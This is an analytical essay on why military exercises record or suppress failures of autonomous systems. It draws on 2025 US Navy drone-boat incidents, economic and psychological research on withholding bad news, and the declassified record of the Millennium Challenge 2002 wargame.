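# Why military exercises surface or suppress unwelcome findings about autonomous system failures

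## How an exercise produces a finding and where it can be lost

A military exercise is any organised event short of combat in which forces, staffs or machines act out operations, from officers moving counters across a map to a squadron of boats at sea. Armed forces depend on exercises to learn, before a war, which of their plans and weapons work. They depend on them especially for autonomous systems, which are machines that, once activated, select and carry out some actions without a human directing each one. But the people who run exercises often have reasons to want them to go well, such as a unit to certify as ready or a programme to defend. The question is when people record a failure they have seen in an exercise, pass it on and fix it, and when they script the exercise to avoid it, restrict information about it or dismiss it.

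In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats during an exercise. The boats rejected their inputs and went to idle, leaving them dead in the water and a hazard to other vessels. Personnel towed them to shore through the night, finishing at nine the next morning. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril Industries. In a routine follow-up report, four sailors described continuous safety and security violations and said the company had misguided the military. They warned of “extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life” unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration at once. The public learned of this six months later, when *Wall Street Journal* reporters who had seen the document described it in a story excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

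Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* carried the company's reply to press coverage of its failed tests. Anduril said that it fails a lot, that its method is constant testing, and that the reported incidents were a small part of thousands of tests a year. This is a fair point about failure rates, but it does not address the sailors' warning about what would happen if nobody changed the configuration.

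Here, a finding is a recorded statement that a system, plan or unit failed or succeeded in a stated way. Suppression is any process by which a failure is missed, left unrecorded, altered in the record, withheld or not acted on. The definition includes accidental as well as deliberate suppression because many of these processes can happen without anyone intending them.

### What each kind of event is for

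A training exercise prepares a unit to fight soon, with the people and equipment it already has. Vogt, Huisingh and Zimmerman, three US Army officers (two of them retired), write in *The Exercise-Experiment (E-E)* (2021) that most such events run in sequence towards an American or coalition victory. They sum up the outlook of an exercise as “must not fail” and that of an experiment as “safe to fail”. In one variant, the command post exercise, the commander, staff and communications take part but the forces are only simulated, according to the Pentagon definition reproduced in the National Academies' *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004). An autonomous weapon in a command post exercise is a set of assumptions in a model, so its programmers' mistakes will not show.

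In a wargame, people make decisions for opposing sides, and rules, models or umpires determine the results. In a typical arrangement described in Richard Kass's *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008), officers playing Blue, the home side, give their course of action to a neutral White Cell. The Red players, who act as the enemy, then plan a counter-move. The White Cell rules on each move with help from simulations, a step called adjudication. In larger exercises, the enemy side is usually called the opposing force and the White Cell is called the control group. The control group's staff run the event, set its limits and rule on results, including whether a win by the opposing force counts.

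An experiment tests cause and effect. Kass defines it as exploring the effects of manipulating proposed capabilities or conditions, so it needs trials to compare, such as some with a new sensor and some without. A demonstration is an event staged to show that a system works. The Pentagon's prototyping handbook, quoted in the Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, defines it more neutrally as determining whether a prototype can do what its makers developed it to do, whereas experimentation stresses the technology to find its limits. The handbook describes red teaming as an effort, often by an independent organisation, to find vulnerabilities. A red team attacks a particular plan or system, while an opposing force plays the enemy in a whole scenario.

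In an operational test, typical users operate a system under realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it is fit for combat. A Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office), oversees this work for many large American programmes. The operational demonstration, an event on the Pentagon's fast route for buying prototypes, is much closer to a test than its name suggests. An independent test agency plans and conducts it with representative units and as little contractor help as possible.

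Problems arise when one event has to serve several of these purposes. In 2019 the US Army ran Orient Shield, an exercise with Japanese forces, together with Cyber Blitz, an experiment with 17 objectives. Headquarters issued separate orders for the two and did not specify which had priority. An experimenter wants to hold conditions steady, change one thing and run the trial again, and accepts that the friendly unit will sometimes lose. An exercise controller, by contrast, moves a struggling unit back on track so that the troops can finish the scenario. Vogt and colleagues write that when the soldiers did not do what the experiment needed, its controllers had to prompt them again. The absence of an expected action might be a result worth recording, but a controller with a schedule sees it as a gap to fill. Vogt and colleagues recommend ranking the purposes in the first order, before planning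 begins.

Mixing a test with a demonstration is worse, because the organisers then need both to find faults and to avoid them in front of the same audience. The Navy designed a July 2025 trial of drone boats “to showcase” the Pentagon's best, as Reuters put it, and two of the boats collided. The Defense Acquisition University notes that participants usually pay their own costs at many of the American events where companies try out prototypes, which also gives firms some reason to treat these events as a chance to sell.

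The best-known example of this confusion is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American event. According to StrategyPage (2002), a military news site, the Department of Defense called it a wargame, an exercise and an experiment, often in the same paragraph. The article also says that many high-level Pentagon wargames are really procedure drills, which check that hundreds of staff officers can follow the same script. The difference between a drill and a contest matters for much of the later evidence, because an opponent wrecking the plan on the first day is a nuisance in a drill but a result in a contest.

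### Six steps from failure to fix

Armed forces have official processes for handling findings. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Lessons Learned Program* has five phases: discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination. Shephard Media reports that NATO calls a lesson "identified" until someone has implemented and validated the change, and only then "learned". Both processes concentrate on what happens after someone has observed something, but with autonomous systems much can go wrong before that. It therefore helps to follow a failure through six steps: people have to provoke it, notice it, record it, attribute it to a cause, send it to someone with authority, and answer it with a fix and a retest.

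*Provoking the failure.* An exercise can reveal a fault only if something triggers it. Scripting, which means fixing actions or outcomes so that events follow a planned course, is the obvious way to prevent that. If the opposing force is told not to jam the radio link, for example, a drone that cannot cope without the link will still perform well. But planners can have legitimate reasons to script. Kass shows that free play, in which each side chooses its own actions and can win or lose, makes results more like war but causes harder to isolate, so no single exercise can fully provide both realism and clear causes. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also puts the combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and teammates that an autonomous system may meet at billions to trillions, so even an honest programme can test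 only a tiny fraction of them.

Observers in an exercise notice failures by comparing what they see with their idea of the standard. This works reasonably well for a platoon clearing a building, but less well for a machine that does the right thing for the wrong reason. The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle whose vision software has learned to stop at a certain shade of red rather than at stop signs. On a course where the only red objects are stop signs, the vehicle would pass and the observers would be satisfied.

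Experiments record findings through a data-collection plan and a full report. Exercises end in an informal after-action review and some slides or entries in a lessons database, which rest mainly on individual observation. Vogt and colleagues add that soldiers in ordinary training have no way to give feedback directly to the developers of their equipment. If controllers restore a unit or a machine so that play can continue, the failure is lost unless someone has already written it down.

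A finding can be lost when it is attributed to the wrong cause. Suppose a unit uses its old sensors on the first day of an exercise and new ones on the second, and finds more targets on the second. The operators may just have had a day's practice. Kass uses this case to show why a result needs trials that rule out other explanations, and he observes that field experiments, the most realistic kind, seldom include multiple trials. He also calls it almost a truism that the main lesson of most experiments is that the new capability was not ready. That is probably accurate, but it is also convenient, because "not ready yet" treats a finding about the design as a matter of time, and a sponsor can say it in good faith year after year.

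*Sending it to someone with authority.* American forces share a database, the Joint Lessons Learned Information System, which has an automated workflow for passing observations from exercises and experiments upward (NDU Press, 2018). But a unit reports through its own commanders, while the power to change an autonomous system's software usually lies with a purchasing office and its contractor. A finding can pass through the unit's entire chain of command without reaching them. It can also reach them as one softened line in a summary, or under a restriction that keeps it from other units with the same machine. The four sailors in the May 2025 exercise had noticed a failure, recorded it, named a cause and asked for a remedy, but they could not order one.

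*Answering it.* A fix needs a retest, especially in software, where a repair can break something else. The guidebook advises testers to add known failure cases to the set they rerun after each code change. But testing can come too late even when everyone acts in good faith. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in 2026 that more than half of the Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines would be under contract before the first had finished its initial operational testing. Sailors may then first learn a vessel's limits in training, fleet exercises or deployment. The same sequence would do more harm with an autonomous vessel, which has no crew aboard to work around a fault.

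### Concealment, ordinary loss and justified dismissal

Some findings are lost because someone conceals a failure, as when a contractor withholds a log to protect a sale or an officer deletes a paragraph to protect a promotion. But much of the loss described in the six steps involves no concealment. An observer may be looking the wrong way, or the exercise may end and the unit fly home before anyone records the fault. The effect is the same for the next force that meets the fault in combat, but the remedies differ, because rules against tampering don't help when no one had time to make a record.

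Some findings should be thrown out, because simulations and test rigs can be wrong. The guidebook warns that deliberately testing failure paths produces false alarms as well as misses. If a model lets a missile fly through a hill and sink a ship, the result is worthless and the control group is right to refloat the ship. But a simulation may also be at fault because it cannot represent something that could happen, such as a novel but realistic enemy tactic. StrategyPage gives this as a common weakness of the Pentagon's computerised wargames. The model's failure doesn't discredit the tactic, and someone still has to find out by other means whether it would work.

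An outsider can rarely tell from the ruling alone why the control group made it. It is more useful to check whether the group recorded the original result and its reason for setting that result aside, and whether anyone ran the case again. A reset made for the sake of training loses only time if the result and the reason are both on file, but without that record it destroys the finding, whatever the controllers intended.

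### Why failures of autonomy are easily lost

An autonomy failure is often harder to inspect afterwards than a jammed gun, because it happens in software, under particular conditions, and in one version and configuration. The Department of Defense notes that some systems are sensitive to small changes in conditions or inputs, and that test results for systems that keep learning after deployment are only a snapshot. A developer can therefore answer almost any finding by saying that it applied only to an earlier build. This is sometimes true, but checking it requires retesting the new build under the old conditions.

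Testers may also be unable to reproduce the failure. The behaviour of machine-learning components comes from training data rather than explicit instructions, and testers cannot always inspect these components directly, so they may not know which feature of the scene triggered the failure. The guidebook calls for them to document what caused each failure and the steps needed to reproduce it. That is hard to do in a sea trial with changing light and other vessels nearby, and a report of a failure that never recurred is easy to dismiss.

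The system's internal record would settle such arguments. It shows what the sensors registered, how the software represented its surroundings and which options it evaluated, so testers can tell a coding error from poor training data or a broken sensor. Engineers have to build that logging into the system before the event, at some cost. Even then, the government may be unable to read the data, which can leave the evidence of a serious fault with the vendor, the party with the strongest interest in a milder explanation. According to the guidebook, testers should expect that vendors may declare key data proprietary and refuse to share them with independent government evaluators, or may keep them in proprietary formats.

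That leaves the person nearest the machine as the easiest explanation. In June 2025 a drone boat under tow off California entered its autonomous mode and capsized the towing vessel. The safety investigation blamed an operator on the dock who had mistakenly sent a command that released the safety lock, according to an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* posted on the blog Isegoria (2026). A source with direct knowledge told Reuters of software failures as well as human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boat's onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Both accounts may be right. Engineers changed the design, adding a physical button to block accidental commands and making the boats display their mode prominently. If the inquiry had stopped at the operator, the fix would have been a reprimand or a refresher course, and the next boat would have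 had the same lock. A finding of operator error returns responsibility for safety to the user, although the Department of Defense itself holds that taking humans out of control shifts it from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

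## Theory, experiments and surveys on reporting bad news

Investigators who blame operator error and look no further may be protecting a contract. They may also have seen the same fault several times without harm and come to see it as normal, or be reluctant to tell a programme manager face to face that the design is wrong. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have each studied part of this problem, but mostly in courtrooms, in companies and among students rather than with weapons, so much of what this section says about autonomous systems is inferred from other settings.

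### Careers and budgets

The simplest explanation is that reporting a failure harms the person who reports it. A failed test can delay a purchase, give legislators a reason to cut a budget and damage a manager's record, whereas a fault that first appears in combat will probably be a successor's problem. If this explanation is right, people would withhold findings mainly when a lot depends on them, such as just before a contract award or a promotion board. The same people would readily report failures when doing so helps them, such as when a failure supports a request for money or embarrasses a competitor.

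Incentives explain why someone would want to hide a failure, but not why hiding it works. Senior officers and legislators know that a contractor wants to sell, so they could discount its good news. Whether that protects them depends on what they know about the testing.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a new autonomous system has a 30% chance of a serious fault. Out of 1,000 such systems, 300 are faulty and 700 are sound. Assume also that tests never flag a sound system, so all 700 pass any test, along with the faulty ones that the test misses.

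If 300 systems are faulty, a free-play test that catches 80% of them finds 240 and misses 60, while a scripted test that catches 10% finds 30 and misses 270. If the organisers use the same free-play test but report only half of what they find, the audience learns of 120 faulty systems and not the other 180.

| Test and reporting | Faulty systems with no failure reported | All systems with no failure reported | Chance of a fault |
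|---|---|---|---|
| Free play, everything reported | 60 | 760 | 60 ÷ 760 = 7.9% |
| Scripted, everything reported | 270 | 970 | 270 ÷ 970 = 27.8% |
| Free play, half reported | 180 | 880 | 180 ÷ 880 = 20.5% |

If *p* is the starting chance of a fault and *d* is the share of faults that testers both catch and report, the chance of a fault after no failure is reported is *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. Reporting half the findings of a test that catches 80% of faults therefore leaves the same risk as reporting all the findings of a test that catches 40%. If the free-play testers report only half their findings, a commander who wrongly believes they reported everything will put the risk at 7.9% when it is 20.5%. The scripted test barely lowers the starting chance of 30%, however honest its organisers are.

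The assumption that there are no false alarms makes every observed failure proof of a fault. If instead one in ten fault-free systems failed because of a bad simulation or a broken range sensor, there would be 70 false alarms alongside the 240 real ones, and a failure would mean only a 77% chance of a fault. A sponsor who wants to dismiss a finding could then truthfully say there was a 23% chance that it was a false alarm.

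### When silence gives the sender away

Economists who study disclosure start from a hopeful result. If sellers can cheaply prove the quality of their goods, and buyers know the sellers have the proof, then all but the worst sellers will publish it. The best sellers publish first. Buyers then think less of everyone who stayed quiet, so the best of the remaining sellers publish too, and this repeats until only the worst have any reason to stay quiet. Buyers can therefore treat silence as the worst possible news.

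Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this argument on 324 laboratory subjects. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie. The other player guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accuracy, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1. About 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 did so, but most with a 2 kept quiet, and they were right to, because guessers guessed too high when the number was withheld. Over 45 rounds, behaviour reached the theoretical result only in the version where players swapped roles and learned the true number after every round. Giving them overall disclosure rates late in the session was not enough.

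Commanders get much worse feedback than those players did. Nobody tells them after each exercise what programme staff left unreported, and they may find out only in a war.

The hopeful result also depends on the audience knowing that the sender has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without changing earnings, and economists building on that work have modelled audiences who do not know how much evidence a sender holds. Suppose every sponsor of the 1,000 systems who runs the free-play test publishes a pass and withholds a failure. If buyers know that all the sponsors ran the test, they can infer that the 240 systems without a published result are all faulty. If only half the sponsors ran it, and buyers cannot tell withheld failures from systems that never got time on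 the range, the group without published results contains 500 untested systems, 150 of them faulty, plus 120 withheld failures. The chance that a system in this group is faulty falls to 270 in 620, or 44%.

For military exercises, this makes it useful to know that a test took place, even when the result is secret. It also gives sponsors a reason not to test. Jin and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which sellers avoid learning about their own products so that nobody can later demand the data.

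Sponsors who do test can hide a few failures among many successes. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) works out a near-optimal strategy for a sender whose audience cannot check for omissions. The sender claims that things are somewhat better than they are, then supplies enough evidence to match what would normally be seen if the claim were true. A drone maker following this strategy would publish hundreds of flights with a believable number of minor faults, rather than claim perfection.

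### When the sponsor chooses the test

A sponsor may be able to influence a decision through the design of a test, without hiding any results. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the standard model of persuasion, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant but must report the full result. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to the conviction of 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, so an implicated defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. The judge convicts all 60, even knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation, because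 no other choice would be better.

The same reasoning applies to the faulty systems. Suppose a buyer will accept a fault risk of up to 20%, and so would refuse an untested system. The best test for the sponsor catches 125 of the 300 faulty systems, or about 42%. That leaves 175 faulty and 700 sound systems, a risk of exactly 20%, so the buyer takes 87.5% of all the systems. With the 80% test, the buyer would take only 76%. The scripted 10% test would leave the risk at 27.8%, which an informed buyer would refuse, so it would help the sponsor only if the buyer did not know how weak it was.

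A sponsor that chooses the test, as US Joint Forces Command did when it designed Millennium Challenge 2002 around its own concepts, can bias the outcome and still report it honestly. Checking only for altered results would not reveal this bias.

Kamenica and Gentzkow defend their assumption of honest reporting for cases such as drug trials, where researchers must register the design in advance. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, relax it. In their model, a sender runs one public test, then may run more in private and show only the results that help. If the audience knows the maximum number of extra tests, the sender is not harmed, because it can run that many uninformative tests and show them all to prove that none is hidden. If the audience is unsure enough about the number, and the sender could gain from selective disclosure after the best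 public test, the audience's suspicion alone always leaves the sender worse off than a binding promise to run no more tests would. Anduril's defence that it runs thousands of tests a year has the same problem, since an outsider does not know how many of them involved the system in question.

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers control both the test and the disclosure of its results. If passing meant completing a course, a drone boat that finished after two near-collisions would get the same result as one that finished cleanly.

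The evidence that people behave this way is less developed than the theory. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) found that laboratory subjects responded to commitment in the predicted direction, but that some senders revealed more than they should have when information was verifiable and less when it was not. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) calls the empirical literature outside the laboratory “quite sparse”. The models are most useful here for showing what a biased sponsor could achieve and where to look for it.

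### Normalisation of deviance

Everyone in those models knows what counts as a failure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can lose that knowledge in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Engineers analysed the damage, decided that enough margin remained and recorded it as an acceptable risk. When the shuttle came back safely, they took the flight as evidence for their decision. They then compared later damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

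This can happen without bad faith. The engineers recorded the damage, discussed it in formal reviews and followed the rules. There was schedule pressure, and on the night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer argued for delay until their own managers overruled them. But by then they were arguing against years of paperwork, some of it their own, in which the damage was treated as tolerable.

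*The MUM Effect*, a summary of research by the consultancy The Decision Lab, gives another explanation of the same disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that engineers put the chance of an engine failure at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. The consultancy suggests that each level softened the figure before passing it up. Softening and normalisation may both have happened, but they would leave different records. If the figure was softened, the records would show a frank estimate at the bottom and an optimistic one at the top. If the fault was normalised, they would show that everyone knew about it and nobody was alarmed.

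Crews have many opportunities to normalise failures in autonomous systems. Suppose a drone boat loses its link and idles on one run in ten, and the crew learns to restart it. After a season, the restart is on the checklist. Nobody has hidden the fault, but the next exercise will not produce a finding about it, because people report a fault as a finding only when it surprises them.

### The reluctance to pass on bad news

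Psychologists have found that people tend to withhold bad news even when they did nothing wrong and have no career at stake. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984), in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, describe their experiment with 36 subjects. While each subject worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in with a message for someone absent, who was to call home for either good or bad news. An actor playing the absent person then arrived. All but one of the subjects mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82% also said that it was good, but when it was bad, only 26% said that it was bad, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything more.

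In a 1972 follow-up by Tesser, Rosen and a colleague, all the subjects passed good news to the person it concerned, but only half passed on bad news. When a bystander came back instead of that person, 85% of subjects described the message, whether it was good or bad. People talk fairly freely about bad news to anyone it does not hurt. By analogy, a sergeant might describe a drone's failure more readily to a visiting analyst than to the officer who championed the drone.

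Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. In a 1980s experiment summarised by The Decision Lab, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had subjects give people their test results. The subjects were slower to give bad results than good ones only when they thought they were visible to the recipient, which suggests that the reluctance is a display of sympathy. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine knowing whether a close friend had passed an exam needed for graduation. Among the 309 students whose answers Dibble analysed, reluctance averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale for bad news and 2.27 for good. Reluctance did not depend on whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email, and fear of distressing the friend predicted it far better than fear of blame.

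The settings may explain some of the conflict, since people have less need to impress a close friend than a stranger. But an older field experiment also suggests that people don't withhold bad news only to appear sympathetic. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, finders returned more cards with good news than with bad everywhere except Madrid, even though nobody was watching them.

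None of these experiments involved a chain of command, and a duty to report may change the result. Head and colleagues put 35 students in the role of a middle manager and told them to pass budget decisions to their subordinates. The researchers expected the students to send bad news by memo, but the students mostly delivered it in person, and did so more often for news about pay than about equipment. However, the students could not stay silent, and they were speaking to people below them.

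Reporting upwards is closer to the military case. In a 1986 survey of more than 300 employees at a public utility, also summarised by The Decision Lab, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani asked whether employees withheld, selectively summarised or distorted information they reported to their supervisors. Employees who trusted their supervisor and found them supportive admitted to less of this, and those unsure of their own role admitted to more. The true amount could be higher because employees were describing their own conduct.

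### Lying to Ourselves

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) is the best-known American military study of false reporting. Wong and Gerras, both US Army War College professors and former Army officers, held discussions with "scores" of officers and some civilians, including captains at two Army posts, majors at Fort Leavenworth, Pentagon staff, and former battalion and brigade commanders. They began with compulsory training. An earlier War College study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of it into 256 available days, and a 2012 inspector general's report found that companies at none of 16 locations could finish everything required before deploying.

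Commanders could rarely report that they had not complied, so officers filed false reports. Most officers at first denied ever doing so, and about 20 minutes later started to describe how they did it. Squads had their cleverest member take an online course nine times, once for each soldier. One captain reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, while believing that they would all break down if they had to move. The staff officers who received such data knew that it was wrong, often because they had once sent it themselves, and one of them told Wong and Gerras that "the façade goes all the way up."

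Wong and Gerras attribute inaccurate reporting to ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. An officer who signs for dozens of trivial requirements comes to see signing as a way to get through the bureaucracy. Career concerns also contribute, since a commander who honestly reports 85% stands out when everyone else reports 100%. A 1970 War College study had already called inaccurate reporting “rampant”.

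The study has clear limits as evidence about tests. Wong and Gerras give no exact sample size and no rates, so readers can't tell how common each practice was. Most of their examples are compliance reports, and some officers insisted that they reported accurately when a report mattered, such as one about a casualty or a unit under fire. By that reasoning, officers would also report a serious weapon failure.

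Other examples suggest that misreporting was not limited to trivial matters. One captain falsified a lieutenant's distance from a bomb blast so that the lieutenant would not be evacuated for a possible brain injury. Soldiers left enemy contacts unreported because each report required a slide presentation. A colonel described how ratings of partner forces fell when an American unit arrived and rose as it prepared to leave. Those ratings are judgements of fighting ability, much like exercise findings. Officers also disagreed about which reports were trivial: some thought it acceptable to hide an accidental weapon discharge, and others were appalled. A sailor deciding whether a drone's odd turn is worth an hour of paperwork has to make a similar judgement with less experience to go on.

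### When a service wants to find failure

Armed forces sometimes change in peacetime despite these pressures, as the political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen (not the Rosen of the MUM experiments) showed in *Winning the Next War* (1991). In his account, major peacetime innovations came when respected senior officers formed a new idea of how the next war would be fought and then opened a path to promotion for younger officers who practised it. A leading case is the US Navy between the world wars, where aviators could rise by showing what aircraft could do to ships, so evidence that battleships were vulnerable helped their careers.

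Rosen's argument is compatible with the incentive explanation, but it implies that incentives can also lead officers to look for failures. Officers building a new branch want to find failures in the old way of fighting. A service that expects war soon, or wants money for a remedy, may want to find them too. But officers building a new branch have much less reason to welcome findings against their own new weapon. This suggests that a drone command would publicise an exercise in which drones sank a crewed ship, but would look less hard at why a third of the drones never arrived.

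### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations leave different evidence, and the earliest place to look is the test plan. If a sponsor steers the result by choosing the test, hard conditions, such as radio jamming or an opponent free to choose its own tactics, will disappear from successive drafts of the plan, though the later reports may be accurate. Under selective disclosure, the plan doesn't change, but some tests that took place are missing from the files. An investigator could estimate how many from range bookings, flight logs or fuel records. Failures should also be rarer in the reports than in the raw logs.

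If career and budget motives suppress unwelcome findings, those findings should become rarer as a purchase decision approaches and reappear once the programme is safe or cancelled. Officers in a rival branch should also report the same fault more often than those who own the system. Overload, the main complaint in *Lying to Ourselves*, would instead suppress good and bad observations alike, and lead to copied text and uniform scores even where nobody had anything to gain.

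If the MUM effect is at work, bad news should be softened when one person reports it to another. An operator's notes would be blunter than the briefing to the commander, and the operator would speak more openly to an outsider. Normalisation would leave no such gap, because operators would call the fault harmless even in private. The fault would appear throughout the record, with a written justification each time, and the limit for what was acceptable would keep moving. Asking these operators what they were hiding would reveal nothing, so an investigator would do better to ask what they had stopped writing down because it happened every time.

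## The declassified record of Millennium Challenge 2002

An outsider can tell these explanations apart only by comparing an exercise's plan, running orders and final report, and Millennium Challenge 2002 is one of the few exercises for which all three are available. From 24 July to 15 August 2002, US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the American services to fight together, ran a war game set in 2007 between the United States (Blue) and a Gulf state (Red). On the fourth day Red wrecked Blue's fleet. The control group restored most of the ships, and Blue went on to win. Red's commander was Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. In a secret memorandum dated 12 August, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper 2002), he listed the ways the control group had limited Red. The Pentagon declassified part of the memorandum in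 April 2024, so readers can now compare it with the command's 752-page report and public statements.

### What the command wanted to learn

Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise, and required it to combine live troops with simulation. It took two years to prepare and involved about 13,500 people at nine live sites and 17 simulation sites. Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it would affect doctrine, training and organisation “like nothing else we've ever done”, according to Nextgov's *Assessing the challenge* (2002).

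The exercise mainly tested rapid decisive operations, the idea that American forces could finish a war in weeks rather than months. General William Kernan, who headed the command, and Major General Dean Cash, who directed its experiments, explained the supporting concepts at a press conference that September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Effects-based operations meant choosing each action, whether an air strike or pressure on the enemy's bankers, for its expected effect on the enemy as a whole. Operational net assessment was a database and a way of working that treated the enemy as a system of linked parts and was supposed to help Blue predict the enemy's reactions.

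The command's analysis plan, as Van Riper quoted it, defined success as “validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision” of rapid decisive operations, but did not mention rejection. An experiment can succeed even if the idea it tests fails, so this omission is less damning than it looks. The Defense Science Board (2003), a panel of outside advisers that reviewed the event's results, also held that an experiment fails only if nobody learns anything. But the Board added that an experiment may find a concept inadequate, an outcome that the plan's definition did not include. The exercise directive also combined demonstration with testing, giving the purpose as to “demonstrate and assess” the concept.

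Van Riper already distrusted the command. In its 2001 experiment, Unified Vision, the control group told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. In *Millennium Challenge*, which is based on interviews with most of the senior officials, Micah Zenko (2015) writes that the command then told Congress the experiment had supported effects-based operations. When Van Riper complained, he was promised that the next year's event would be honest and allow free play.

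### Limits on Red from the start

Red could not begin any significant attack from nine in the evening until nine in the morning, although it could respond to Blue. The control group explained that Blue lacked the staff to run its side of the simulation around the clock. The group changed the rule twice in the first week, and the version of 29 July said that on land Red would not initiate combat “but Blue may”. Zenko describes the night rule as binding both sides, which doesn't fit that wording. The staff shortage was real, but a pause for both sides would have dealt with it equally well, whereas the rule as written also protected Blue from a surprise attack for half of every day.

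Blue's forces also reached the Gulf unopposed. Red had wanted to use the 17 days between the last planning event and the first day of play to lay mines and fire missiles from unidentified merchant ships. The control group refused because Blue could not have adjusted its orders during that time. Once play began, Red asked for terrorists to shoot down an aircraft carrying Blue's reinforcements. The control group refused again, because the computer processing Blue's deployment schedule was short of memory and nobody could stop or change the run. Neither reason was sinister, but together the refusals meant that the event did not test whether Blue could get its forces to the war on time, as a rapid operation requires.

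Blue also had weapons that would not exist by 2007. Red's planners had to justify in detail every capability they wanted for that year, while Blue received an airborne laser and ship-launched missiles that could shoot down ballistic missiles. The Navy expected the first 50 of those missiles in 2008. Van Riper counted 117 firings (68 of one kind and 49 of another), 67 more than Blue could have had even if the 50 arrived a year early.

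Planners may reasonably give one side future weapons to see how its staff would use them, but not to test whether the weapons work. Van Riper wrote that nobody should draw any conclusion from the apparent success of Blue's missile defences. He was more cautious about Blue's other future equipment, saying that the exercise was too coarse to show what difference the equipment had made.

### Nineteen ships or four

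Blue sent Red an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever Red did, so he struck first. Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rushed the fleet. The salvo overwhelmed Aegis, the system that tracks and intercepts incoming missiles. Zenko puts the loss at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, and Van Riper recalled that the attack took five or perhaps ten minutes.

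Van Riper's table compares the two surviving sets of rulings on the damage, one by the control group and one by a retired Navy officer with 30 years of experience in surface warfare, who had commanded a unit that taught sailors damage control. The control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. It often ruled ships fully operational that the officer judged destroyed or out of action. The officer put the amphibious ship *Cleveland* out of action, but the control group ruled that it was damaged and could still make 15 knots. The officer's distinction between "destroyed" and "out of action" also suggests that "sunk", the usual word in retellings, is too strong for some of the 19.

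Staff later found that a fault in the way the models were linked had favoured Red by preventing Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The expert therefore removed every hit by an air-launched missile and judged the damage again. This saved the cruiser *Antietam*, one of the roughly 15 ships by which the two rulings differed.

Kernan described two other problems, both potentially larger. The live ships in the landing had to stay in narrow training lanes close to the coast, and the simulation copied their positions. This put Blue's simulated fleet in view of Red's shore, when the Navy would normally have kept it over the horizon. The model of the ships' self-defence systems was designed for the open sea. In crowded waters it began attacking commercial traffic, so controllers shut it off. Kernan thought this might explain some of the losses to cruise missiles. The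 expert's correction, as Van Riper describes it, covered only air-launched missiles, so the result of 27 July cannot show how many ships Red would have destroyed in a real war.

The attack may still have taught something about ships near a hostile coast. *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003), the Navy's public report on the experiment it ran inside the larger event, describes Blue's mission as securing passage through a strait. Blue's ships would therefore have had to come within range at some point. When a reporter suggested to Cash that this was supposed to be a test of fighting in crowded coastal waters, Cash disagreed and pointed to the modelling problems. He then asked why Blue's staff had not anticipated the attack.

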